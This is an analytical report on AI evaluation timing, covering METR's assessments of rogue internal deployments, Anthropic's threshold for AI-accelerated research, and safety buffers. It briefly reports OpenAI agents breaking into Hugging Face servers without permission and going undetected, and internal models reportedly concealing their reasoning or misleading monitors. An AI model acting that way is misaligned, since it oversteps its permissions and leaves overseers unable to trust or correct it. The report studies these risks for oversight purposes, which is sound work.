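Between 16 February and 16 March 2026, before the break-in, the outside evaluator METR assessed the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It published the results in May. The companies gave METR access to the models and their unedited reasoning, along with information about how staff used and monitored the models. METR asked whether the agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs on its own without human knowledge or permission.

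METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined whether AI agents had the means, motive and opportunity to act harmfully, with opportunity depending on the company's safeguards. It concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for small rogue deployments. They did not have the means to make such a deployment highly robust, meaning able to survive determined efforts to shut it down. METR expected the plausible robustness of such deployments to increase substantially in the following months.

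OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face about four months after the assessment ended and two months after METR published it. The agents worked together without permission, ran code on other people's servers and went undetected by OpenAI for days. This was not quite the rogue deployment METR had described, because OpenAI had started the agents itself for a test, but METR's warning was early, specific and roughly right. However, no company had promised to act on such a conclusion, so the assessment was not an evaluation trigger. METR tentatively planned to repeat it in late 2026. A company testing at that interval would by then have missed most of the year's incidents.

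METR did not tie the assessment to any model's release, which makes it better suited to internal risks than a test of one finished product. It covered the companies' monitoring and working practices as well as their models. But METR's agreements gave the companies considerable control over the evidence. Any of the four companies could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its private information, and a company with a serious problem would have had the strongest reason to do so. Each could also redact that information. METR admits that it sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant.

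METR has since asked companies to keep a systematic log of incidents and allow deeper investigation of the most serious ones, preferably by independent researchers, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. This would be an easy improvement. OpenAI already had the material for such a log in the signs from May and June, but nobody had put them together.

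### How far ahead are the internal models?

Customers and regulators judge progress mostly from public models, so they see a dangerous capability later than the company does. METR's November study of Anthropic included a chart of the company's public and internal models, which allows a rough estimate of the delay. Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* compared the best model available to most Anthropic employees with the best public one, day by day from late February to late September 2026. The internal model was ahead by about five points on average on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. His estimate ranges from 4.5 to 5.4, depending partly on how he treats a period when Anthropic had withdrawn a public model.

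The industry usually gains 14 to 15 points a year, so a five-point gap is about four months of progress. Anthropic's own models have recently improved about twice as fast, so for Anthropic the gap is about two months of progress. By Naam's rule of thumb, five points also correspond to one doubling of the time horizon. A regulator who waited for a public model to cross a threshold would need a buffer about twice as wide as a regulator who could see the internal models.

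The gap varies widely around this average, closing when the company releases its best model and opening again when staff get the next one. Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos from the general public for more than four months, by AI Futures Notes' count. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three more models between July and October that it had not released by early November. Brinton's figures cover only one company, and nobody has published a comparable chart for OpenAI or Google.

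A score on an index does not capture everything that staff can do and outsiders cannot. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Zvi quotes, points out that companies can run their models with vastly more computation than ordinary customers can, so they would have an advantage even with identical models. Thibault Sottiaux, the product lead for OpenAI's programming tool Codex, said in September that Astra was probably the company's biggest competitive advantage while it was unreleased. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him as saying that it had brought some plans forward by six months. He was promoting a new product, but his claim helps explain why a company would much rather postpone a release than stop using a model itself.

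Outsiders also know little about how unreleased models behave. In November, Axios reported, citing more than two dozen sources, that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI considered some internal models too dangerous to release. According to IBTimes UK's summary, *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, some of the models had concealed how they reached their answers or given misleading explanations to satisfy the people monitoring them. The sources are anonymous, and the public cannot tell how often this happened. Anthropic replied that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it might slow down even if that hurt the company. If the reports are right, this behaviour weakens the monitoring both companies now depend on.

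Anthropic's reason for secrecy is not only commercial. Sam McCandlish, one of its founders, accepts that the redactions in METR's study make it harder to check. He says publishing what drives the company's progress would give others a roadmap for going faster, according to a statement in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). This is a reasonable argument for withholding training methods, but a much weaker one for withholding incidents, test scores and the dates on which staff got access to a model, which a company could disclose without teaching its rivals much.

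In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (2026), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel expects the gap to widen. He argues that a public release takes a lot of work on filters, legal questions and product features that a company does not need for its own research. As progress speeds up, the same few months of delay also means a larger difference in ability. A company that expected AI to improve itself rapidly might then see little point in releasing its best models at all. But the companies still need customers' money to pay for computing, and OpenAI began releasing Astra within a month of announcing that it might be Critical. Patel wants a public release to be part of the waiting period that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed before a new model may help build its successor.

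### Who has to check a model before staff use it?

Companies have begun to review models before internal use, though less thoroughly than before a release. OpenAI's alignment evaluation of Astra was one such review, and Google DeepMind said in September 2025 that it would extend its safety case reviews to large-scale internal use of models that reach its thresholds for AI research. These reviews happen early enough to help against misuse by staff, but too late for a model that misbehaves in training, as OpenAI's research model did before anyone had decided whether to use it more widely.

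California's SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risk from internal use. They must review whether their safeguards are adequate before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company. They must also send the state's emergency services office a summary of their internal-use risk assessments every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. SB 53 was the only one of three such state laws in force when Transformer compared them in July.

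The law sets no minimum standard for the safeguards. Transformer reports that a single adviser reviews the summaries, the public doesn't see them, and the state cannot order a company to change course because of what they contain. An earlier version of the bill would have made the summaries public, but the companies opposed it. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly identical wording on internal use. Illinois will require outside audits from 2028, but the auditors will check only whether a company follows its own plan.

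Companies may not have to report even a serious accident. According to Mackenzie Arnold, a lawyer who works on AI policy, the Hugging Face break-in seemingly would not have qualified as a reportable incident under any of the three laws. OpenAI disclosed it anyway. It took longer to disclose the case of the model that published its test results, doing so at least ten weeks after the event and two months after celebrating the same model's mathematical achievements.

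The EU's Code of Practice comes closer to a trigger that fires before release. Signatories must complete a full risk assessment before they place a model on the European market. During development they must also run lighter evaluations at points they define in advance, such as when training reaches a certain amount of computation or more people get access. They must protect the model against theft, including by insiders, throughout its life. But the AI Act's duties apply mainly to models on the market, and its preamble exempts a model used only for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights. A research model that a company never meant to sell, like the one that broke into Hugging Face, could arguably fall outside the Act until after it had done harm.

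## Does AI-driven research shorten the time between models?

AI-driven research is AI research and development that AI systems carry out or speed up. If a new model writes code and runs experiments faster than the last one did, its successor arrives sooner. This can shorten the warning for later models even if the new model never goes on sale, because its developer may still use it to build them. Careful evaluations don't speed up to match, because people still have to interview staff, read transcripts and agree on what a result means, and a laboratory trial takes as long as its experiments.

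Suppose that a thorough evaluation takes eleven weeks and that a single team starts on the newest model whenever it is free.

| Time between models | Largest share of models the team can assess | Newer models finished before the first assessment ends |
|---|---|---|
| 16 weeks | All | 0 |
| 8 weeks | 73% | 1 |
| 4 weeks | 36% | 2 |
| 2 weeks | 18% | 5 |

Hiring more teams would increase the share of models that are assessed, but it would not change the last column. With four weeks between models, three teams could assess every model, but each model would already have two successors by the time its results were ready.

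A developer could instead use the extra speed to make each model a larger advance over the last, while keeping the old interval between models. Evaluators could then assess every model, but a single advance would be more likely to cross the whole safety buffer.

### METR's study of Anthropic

The most detailed evidence that this has begun comes from METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. METR assigned the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to the work for eleven weeks, from mid-August to late October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training computation, headcounts, spending on AI agents and internal surveys. It also interviewed about fifteen key employees on agreed subjects that excluded the most sensitive ones.

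METR judges overall that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3. It bases this partly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is rising 1.9 times as fast, and partly on non-public evidence. Anthropic's own policy also sets its threshold at a twofold speedup.

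METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the present speed-up, and is confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause. 80,000 Hours, a career-advice nonprofit that makes podcasts about AI risk, explains the rest of the reasoning that Anthropic allowed METR to publish. A hiring spree, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration, but METR doubts that any of them would have kept it going for a year. The acceleration also began around the time Claude became able to write code unaided for hours. One researcher told METR that promising directions had come about because "people can spam 10 ideas at Claude and just see what sticks".

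Anthropic's staff make much larger claims. In informal polls on Slack, users of the best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. Infobae reports that METR treated these answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and an individual's productivity gain is not the same as the whole company's.

METR also looked for bottlenecks that might stop progress in the next twelve months, such as a shortage of computation, data or new algorithmic ideas. It found no significant ones, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times as it received more detailed information, and it is not confident in its conclusion.

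Readers have to take much of this on trust, because Anthropic redacted METR's estimates of algorithmic progress and details of the bottlenecks. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports some disagreement within METR's team, though most of those on the project came to accept the twofold estimate. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computation between safety and capabilities. METR disclosed that Anthropic had offered a job to one team member, who declined it, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed that member's work.

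The index measures tasks that are easy to grade, such as coding problems with a right answer, so research that is harder to grade may not have sped up as much. The index could also understate the acceleration. Models' mathematics scores have not accelerated much, even though models have started to solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

### How quickly did the findings go out of date?

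METR's study includes the three unreleased models that Anthropic finished training between July and October, as Models 2, 3 and 4. According to The Indian Express, training ended in August–September for Model 3 and September–October for Model 4, around the time of METR's study. A snapshot taken on the first day would have missed both, but METR had continuing access to internal data and could add the new scores as they appeared. For that reason, its estimate is higher than the 1.7 in Anthropic's own document for Claude Haiku 5.5.

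Reviews of finished reports were less timely. On the same day in November, METR published its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), which covers the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from those models was low, but thought they had plausibly already crossed their early-warning threshold. The public learned this sixteen weeks after 15 July, and Anthropic had finished training two more models by then.

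The same thing had happened in the spring. Anthropic published its first Risk Report in February, then announced Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 before METR (2026) concluded on 8 May that the report's section on automated research did not adequately support its findings. METR could avoid some of this delay by reviewing a draft before Anthropic publishes it.

OpenAI's releases are also close together. It began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, and Mowshowitz's *AI #196*, an update for Thanksgiving (26 November), mentions the release of a successor, Astra 6.2. An eleven-week study of Astra that began on launch day would have ended on 19 November, at most about a week before Astra 6.2 came out and possibly after.

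It is harder to show that AI-driven research is the reason for the shorter gaps between models. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 less than three months after Opus 4.5, and Mythos Preview two months after that. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration*, a post written that spring, Benjamin Todd thought Mythos Preview's scores were more likely due to a fluke or an unusually large training run than to AI's help with the research. Competition gives companies another reason to release more often.

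Counting models also exaggerates the number of generations. In METR's chart, Model 2 and an early version of Model 3 each have the same date as a public model. The commenter dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, infers that each pair is two versions of the same underlying model. The models in each pair score 1.6 to 1.7 points apart on the index, about three weeks of progress at Anthropic's recent pace of 29 points a year. An evaluator can probably treat such a pair as one model for most purposes, if someone checks that the later training did not add a dangerous skill.

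### Is Anthropic accelerating or catching up?

The philosopher Toby Ord has made a strong objection to the figure of 1.9. Mythos Preview came from a much larger training run than its predecessors, and a larger run usually brings a one-off jump in scores. He finds that, allowing for the jump, the remaining scores rise only about 1.4 times as fast as before. Dprkay redrew METR's chart with a jump at Mythos Preview and found that the slope afterwards was 1.63 times the earlier one. METR's alternative analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9.

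The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores are only the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic did not redact, not the main reason for its conclusion. 80,000 Hours adds that the redacted evidence made METR take the twofold figure more seriously. This may well be true, but nobody outside METR and Anthropic can check it.

When METR compared Anthropic's models with every company's instead of with Anthropic's own earlier ones, the speed-up shrank to 1.4. This may be because Anthropic's earlier scores understated its progress, or because it tunes its models to the benchmarks less than its rivals do. Naam attributes much of the acceleration to Anthropic catching up after being behind, which also fits the steady rise of about 14 points a year in Epoch AI's index of the best models from any company.

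In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist uses this to suggest a different cause. Progress at the front of the field roughly doubled in pace in 2024, when companies began training models to reason at length before answering. Nearly all of that speedup came from OpenAI. Anthropic's pace did not change then, but roughly doubled in late 2025. Each company seems to have had one doubling, and the field as a whole did not speed up twice. Nobody credited AI assistants with OpenAI's doubling, because they were not good enough in 2024. Anthropic's doubling could have come from the same change in training methods, a year later.

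OpenAI's faster pace also lasted, without AI's help, which weakens the argument that only AI's help could have sustained the acceleration for so long. METR accepts that other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, but claims that AI has since become the main cause. Most of its evidence for this is in the interviews and the redacted material. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tested the twofold finding on public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but the results convinced him. So the faster pace at Anthropic is probably real, but the 80 percent figure is much less certain.

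For the width of a safety buffer, the cause matters less than the pace. By Naam's rule of thumb of five index points to a doubling, Anthropic's earlier pace of 15.5 points a year gives a doubling about every four months. A developer that tests every six months and takes six to respond needs an eightfold buffer at that pace. If progress speeds up by a factor s, the capability goes through s times as many doublings in the same twelve months, and the buffer has to be

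8^s.

| Speed-up | Buffer needed |
|---|---|
| 1.3 (low end of METR's range) | 15 |
| 1.4 (Ord) | 18 |
| 1.9 (METR, from Anthropic's index) | 52 |
| 3 (high end of METR's range) | 512 |

Even using the sceptics' figure, a buffer that was just wide enough in 2025 is now less than half as wide as it should be. The rule of thumb is rough, and only the first two of these widths are realistic. But a developer that tests monthly and stops as soon as a test crosses the threshold would have to widen its buffer only from 1.2-fold to 1.4-fold if the pace doubled.

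### Can the acceleration sustain itself?

A one-time doubling of the pace would be a large problem, but it would not grow. If each model speeds up work on the next, the interval between models could keep shrinking. Suppose each generation multiplies the speed of research by a, and the next generation takes b times as much research as the last because researchers have already found the easier improvements. Each interval is then b/a times as long as the one before.

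With a = 1.5 and b = 1.2, intervals that start at 16 weeks shrink to 12.8, then 10.2, then 8.2, so an eleven-week evaluation no longer fits once the interval reaches 10.2 weeks. Chips and training runs would eventually stop the shrinking, since otherwise every future generation would arrive within 80 weeks. With a = 1.2 and b = 1.5, the intervals lengthen to 20 and then 25 weeks. AI would still be helping, but the company would have to keep adding staff or computation to keep the interval at 16 weeks.

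Research needs computers for experiments as well as people to design them, so overall progress speeds up less than researchers' productivity does. Todd reports Greenblatt's estimate from spring 2026 that AI had made researchers about 1.6 times as productive, and reckons that this would make overall progress only 1.2 times as fast. If the same relation holds for larger gains, doubling the pace of progress would take a sixfold gain in productivity, and METR's guess that AI supplies 80 percent of a 1.9-fold speed-up would take about a fourfold gain. That fourfold gain is a third of what Anthropic's staff claim, so METR's conclusion does not depend on believing them, but it is far more than Greenblatt's estimate. According to Mowshowitz, Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 this year and has since said that he was seriously wrong.

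In July, METR published a post by Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham on a paper that models whether this feedback could be strong enough to sustain the acceleration. In the sketch above, that depends on whether a exceeds b when people and computation stay fixed. METR's study of Anthropic was the best chance so far to measure both, but the public version omits the algorithmic estimates and the analysis of bottlenecks. Before the study, METR thought a marked acceleration would be surprising, because of diminishing returns and the field's dependence on computation.

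The public scores don't yet show the acceleration compounding. On nostalgebraist's reading of the sparse data, Anthropic's line bent once and has been roughly straight since. METR mentions evidence that some growth rates have recently increased further, which would mean that it is underestimating the acceleration. It also sees a significant risk that further progress will lead to even faster acceleration. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), Ajeya Cotra writes that, in the extreme case, simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) within a year, but only if the acceleration compounds. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the study and did not see the unredacted report.

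AI-driven research still depends on people, which slows it down. Researchers told METR that AI speeds up their work mainly by assisting staff, and METR concluded that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training a model on its own. Anthropic's Sam McCandlish made the same point in his response to the study. As long as this holds, researchers have to choose what to try and judge what worked, so their working hours limit how short the time between models can get. This limit may not last, because researchers also described early signs of AI contributing independently to several parts of the training process.

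### Could evaluation keep pace?

If AI can speed up a developer's research, it can presumably speed up an evaluator's. METR used free access to Anthropic's models for this work, mostly to analyse data. The time this could save depends on how much of the work AI can do. If data analysis were half of an eleven-week study and AI made it instantaneous, the study would still take five and a half weeks. Most of that time would go to interviews, arguments over ambiguous evidence and negotiations over redactions. Anthropic's two leading experts on measuring the acceleration spent a lot of time helping METR and could not have done the same for several teams at once.

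Continuing access helps more, because an evaluator who already knows the data can update an estimate when a model finishes training instead of starting again. Updating takes less time, but the company can still start using the model for research before the update is ready. McCandlish cites the study as an example of why evaluators inside a company are useful.

Amodei's proposed waiting period before a new model may help build its successor would directly limit how fast this feedback loop runs. If the wait were eleven weeks, older models could keep helping with research, but each turn of the loop would take at least eleven weeks, and an evaluation of that length would finish before the new model had contributed anything. Unlike the interval in Google DeepMind's former sixfold rule, a wait stated in weeks stays the same length however fast the research goes. It would have to cover models that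 the company never intends to release, since those may be doing the research.

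## Did Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven research fire in time?

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for the kind of speed-up that METR measured, and on 10 November 2026 the company declared that it had met the threshold. The danger is that a company's use of its own models speeds up research until its staff can no longer check what they are building. Postponing a release doesn't help with that, which makes this a hard case for if-then commitments.

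### What the threshold measures

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) describes two ways Anthropic can meet the threshold. One is to have a model that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The other is to "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of AI progress, so that one year brings what would otherwise take two. Anthropic notes that doubling researchers' productivity would not be the same as doubling the pace of progress.

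Anthropic compares its pace of progress with what it would expect if AI made no significant contribution to research, and with the fastest extended progress it has seen without such help. A doubling counts only if automation, and not just more staff or computation, plausibly accounts for a substantial part of it, and the trend, if it continues, seems likely to produce even greater acceleration.

Anthropic has changed the threshold's wording. In 2025 the lower threshold was a model that could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher, and the higher one was a dramatic acceleration of progress. In February 2026, when Anthropic replaced its promise to pause, it measured acceleration against the pace of 2018–2024. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an updated threshold for automating AI research among the policy changes since the February report.

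The 2018–2024 pace is fixed, but the pace Anthropic would reach today without AI depends on how much of the recent gain it credits to AI. If, as in METR's figures, Anthropic's index is rising 1.9 times as fast as before and AI supplies 80 percent of the speed-up, the pace without AI would be about 1.18 times the old one. Anthropic would then be moving at nearly twice its old pace, but only about 1.6 times today's pace without AI.

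The words "or expect" matter because a doubling takes a long time to observe. Suppose that the pace doubles overnight and the company measures its progress over the previous twelve months. After t months, that year contains 12 − t months at the old pace and t months at the new one, so the measured pace is

((12 − t) + 2t)/12 = 1 + t/12

times the baseline. This is 1.25 after three months and 1.75 after nine, and it reaches 2 only after a full year. If the pace had doubled in October 2025, the measure would have stood at about 1.8 in mid-July 2026.

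A shorter measuring period gives an earlier answer but uses very few models, which is why moving the bend in Anthropic's trend line by one model changed the estimated speed-up so much. Any measure based on benchmark scores also lags, because researchers finish the work behind a model before anyone can score it.

### The risk reports of February and August

In February 2026 Anthropic argued that there was a very low risk that Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, would cause a catastrophe by automating research and development in any field. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, from May, accepts the conclusion but not the argument for it.

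Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. METR's earlier research had also shown that people struggle to give calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one.

METR's objection to the overall argument matters more for timing. METR said Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up AI research before it could fully automate it. It asked the company to report other evidence that would change before the capability of concern appears.

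If METR had relied on Anthropic's evidence alone, it would probably have disagreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low. It agreed because, after the model's release, its own evaluations had found the model incapable of research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that it had automated one. This was a reasonable way to judge Opus 4.6 in May, but it meant waiting to see what the model did. With a dangerous model, that wait would have taken up the time the warning was meant to provide.

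Anthropic published its second report on 14 August, covering models up to 15 July. A security blogger's commentary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report*, says the company rated the risk from automated research "low", but less confidently than before because its best tests had topped out. This time Anthropic did cite leading indicators, which it said pointed to an acceleration of less than twofold. It was fairly confident that something other than AI had caused the 2025 speed-up, but believed its models had been a key factor in sustaining the faster trends until July.

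Anthropic was less sure in the private version, which METR read. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate was just below two, and that it thought this was more likely too high than too low. But Anthropic added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated from the private figures that one of the leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgment that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

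Anthropic's public statement was literally true, since 1.97 is less than two. But the difference is much smaller than the uncertainty in any of these estimates, including METR's. A company that compares such an imprecise estimate with an exact threshold can defend either answer about whether the threshold was crossed.

Anthropic's 2025 rule for weapons put the burden of proof on the company. Under a similar rule for AI-driven research, Anthropic would have had to act once it admitted that it had plausibly passed the threshold. The actual threshold depends on what Anthropic observes or expects, so a plausible crossing did not oblige it to act.

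In its 5 November review, METR considered it plausible that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by 15 July. However, Zinner reports that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the company had not.

Estimates of where Anthropic stood relative to the threshold after July varied. Zvi notes that Anthropic put the speed-up at 1.5 or more in its document for Opus 5.5, released in September, and at about 1.7 in the one for Haiku 5.5. METR's Ajeya Cotra compared METR's findings with the policy and thought that Anthropic had crossed the threshold by November.

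### Three versions of a prospectus

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and had to describe its main risks to investors in a prospectus. National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1* dates the first public version to 26 October and an amended version to 2 November. A second amendment followed on 10 November. Zinner compared what Anthropic wrote about its threshold in the three versions.

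In a filing on 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not identify a significant acceleration "until after it has occurred". According to Outlook India's *Anthropic's IPO Reality Check*, Anthropic also warned in the filing that AI-assisted research could advance its models' capabilities faster than it could develop and apply safety measures.

On 2 November Anthropic added that it had previously failed to identify such an acceleration until afterwards, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

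Eight days later, Anthropic determined that the threshold had been met. It said it based this on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models. It removed a sentence saying that it had not designated any current model as exceeding the threshold, but kept the admission about its past failure. It was still assessing the data and working out what meeting the threshold implied.

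The system card (a published account of a model's testing) for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic's newest released model, is dated the day before. Anthropic did not believe this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and did not think it was close to replacing the company's research staff. As Zinner points out, this doesn't contradict the filing, because the card covers one model and the determination concerns the company's direction.

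The basis for the determination is hard to check. Anthropic didn't specify which future models it had in mind, how much acceleration it expected from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of a future model's scores during its study but couldn't publish them because Anthropic redacted them. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

Anthropic announced in a prospectus that its threshold had been crossed, so the determination may partly reflect legal caution. Companies can be sued for leaving a serious risk out of a prospectus, which gives them a strong reason to include warnings they might not otherwise make. Some investors may also have read the announcement as good news, since it means that Anthropic expects to improve its products twice as fast.

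On 5 November, Sam McCandlish said in a statement that ETV Bharat reproduced that Anthropic would, in the coming weeks, share its own analysis of the speed of progress. The analysis would cover where the company stood relative to its policy and new steps to strengthen safety and security.

### The case that it fired late

If Anthropic crossed the threshold on 15 July, it took 118 days to declare it. Its models' index was rising by about 29 points a year, so it would have risen by more than nine points in that time. By Naam's rule of thumb, that is nearly two doublings of the time horizon. An eightfold safety buffer is three doublings, so a company relying on one would have lost almost two-thirds of it before the trigger fired.

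Anthropic's admission of 2 November also comes close to conceding the timing critique. The company has the best data on its own progress and employs specialists to measure it, yet it recognised an acceleration only afterwards. It also wrote that much of its evidence "is derived from lagging indicators".

Measurement caused only part of the delay. Anthropic's private report included the words "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2" by 14 August. Much of the delay after that came from interpreting the evidence and deciding what to say about it, so a better test might not have shortened that delay.

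The threshold also covered expected increases. If an indicator stands at 1.97 and the underlying trend is still speeding up, it is easy to foresee that it will pass two. Anthropic would presumably answer that it thought its central estimate was probably too high, and that the policy also requires AI to be a substantial cause. Both points are fair, but they concern how much doubt should delay a response, and under the rule for weapons that doubt would have counted in favour of acting.

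### The case that it fired early

Anthropic says it made the determination before any single model met the threshold. The critique assumes that a trigger can only confirm an existing capability, but a forecast can anticipate one. Researchers at both organisations mostly leaned against the view that the threshold had been crossed in July, and METR agreed that the risk was low at the time. METR also describes this as an "early warning threshold", which suggests that a company can meet it before a catastrophe becomes possible.

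The danger comes later, at full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor with no human involvement. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a hostile commentary on Dario Amodei's essay, Amodei wrote on 30 November that no current model can do this, but that one may be able to soon.

Evidence published after the determination also fits Anthropic's expectation. On 20 November, Kinniment and colleagues reported that public models were rapidly improving at skills relevant to AI research.

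But a threshold that fires before full recursive self-improvement could still fire too late. A gradual speed-up in AI research could do harm well before a model can work alone, because staff would have less time to find faults in each model before the next one arrives. METR made a similar point in May when it criticised Anthropic for considering only full automation.

Anthropic therefore probably declared the threshold met around the time its overall pace doubled, or a few months later, but before the most dangerous stage. The forecast does not appear to have led Anthropic to declare this far ahead of the acceleration, since METR found that the company was already improving its models about twice as fast in October.

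### Were the safeguards in place?

According to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* (recursive self-improvement), Anthropic planned that by the time it reached this threshold, it would have taken serious steps to make its models harder to steal and would be monitoring everything that happens in its own AI development. These plans, which Zinner describes in more detail, were at different stages when the trigger fired.

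| Planned safeguard | State of the work in autumn 2026 |
|---|---|
| Internal testers who find more jailbreaks than the public bug-bounty programme | Completed on 6 October |
| Risk reports with outside review | Two reports published, and METR had reviewed the sections on automated research in both |
| Records of all critical development work, with AI searching them for threats from staff or models | Some automated monitoring of internal use and training by August, with limitations that Anthropic acknowledged |
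| Ambitious security research to protect model weights | Under way since April, but no protection against capable states by August |
| Systematic alignment assessments, using adversarial tests and study of models' inner workings | Anthropic assessed individual models, and delayed its next one partly to improve alignment |

The completed item shows that early preparation can work. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* gives a target date of 1 January 2027, and the company finished almost three months early. It built an automated system for finding jailbreaks and compared its results with those of the bug-bounty programmes it had run between 20 April and 11 September. But the goal concerned filters against help with chemical and biological weapons. These filters protect the public from misuse and do almost nothing to help staff supervise models doing research.

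Monitoring matters more for this threshold, and Anthropic calls its aim an "eyes on everything" state. Anthropic was less confident in its filing, where it warned that as it used Claude to speed up its work, it "may lose visibility across certain processes" until no person or group could easily understand or control them. The plan addresses that risk, but a record of everything is useful only if someone can interpret it. If AI searches the record, staff also have to trust a model to report on other models.

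Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to pause. In February the company had given up its unconditional promise to do so, and its two remaining promises to delay apply only if it has a clear lead or if all its rivals are demonstrably careful. Neither was likely to apply. Amodei wrote that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Google had released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November, and one of its managers had reported early signs of recursive self-improvement in September.

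### What Anthropic did next

Anthropic slowed down somewhat anyway. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) proposes laws that would include speed limits on recursive self-improvement, and says Anthropic has taken first steps towards following them voluntarily. He confirmed in a post that the company had delayed pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks.

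Freedom Bunker reports that pretraining will start in January instead of November, so that Anthropic can strengthen security around the new model's weights and improve its alignment. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay, and that he would extend it if he wasn't satisfied by January. The company also paused the general release of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse.

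The delay shows that Anthropic did not think its existing protections were good enough for the next model. It also came at the right point, before the new model existed. Delaying pretraining, unlike delaying release, gives the security team more time before there is a model to steal.

Anthropic also introduced a 14-day waiting period, during which a newly trained model that advances the frontier may not work on future models, except on safety research. This limits AI-driven research directly, but independent evaluations often need at least twice that long. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which a qualified agency could extend. A study as long as METR's, which took about 77 days, would fit within 90 days but not 60.

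Whether all this is early enough depends on how soon AI takes over the research. Zvi quotes Benjamin Todd's extrapolation from Anthropic's internal data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and plausibly comes close to fully automating it by the end of that year. Counting from 10 November 2026, that leaves about eight months before the first date and nearly fourteen before the second. Automation may take longer than this if research runs short of computation or ideas.

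Eight months could be enough for better monitoring and a longer waiting period, but probably not for securing the weights against states. If securing them takes two years, as in the earlier illustration, work that began with the declaration would finish in November 2028.

If Anthropic had made the declaration in mid-July, it would have gained four months, still too little for that safeguard. To have two years before the end of 2027, it would have needed a trigger that fired by the end of 2025, three months after the pace changed. At that point, progress measured over the previous year would have been only about 1.25 times as fast, short of the doubling that the threshold requires.

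## Which harms can be dealt with after they first occur?

How much warning a trigger has to give depends on what people can still do once the harm has begun. Four more months of warning would not have been enough for Anthropic to secure its weights against states. If a company were four months late with filters against online fraud, more people would lose money, but the company could still stop most later fraud.

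The condition for an early enough trigger, warning time ≥ response time, sets the deadline at the day serious harm becomes possible. For harms that people can put right, this is stricter than necessary. A looser condition is

warning time + tolerable delay ≥ response time,

where the tolerable delay is how long the harm could go on before the damage became too great to accept or repair.

In the earlier example, the company that tested only for the dangerous capability had its safeguards ready three months late. If the capability was helping people commit fraud, the delay would allow three months of extra fraud. Suppose instead that it was helping people engineer a pandemic, and that without safeguards there was a 2 percent chance each month of someone causing one. The delay would then create a nearly 6 percent risk of a pandemic that the late safeguards couldn't undo, so almost no delay is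 tolerable for such a harm.

### Five tests

Five questions help to estimate the tolerable delay.

1. Can people survive the first instance? This is about society as a whole, because almost any serious harm can kill someone.
2. Can anyone reverse it? Some steps do no damage themselves but leave people unable to prevent later damage, and these count as irreversible too.
3. Does it spread faster than people can respond? If the cases of a disease double every five days, they multiply 64-fold in a month, so a response that is a month late faces a far larger problem.
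4. Would anyone notice? Nobody responds to a harm they don't know about, and they may respond wrongly if they don't know that AI caused it.
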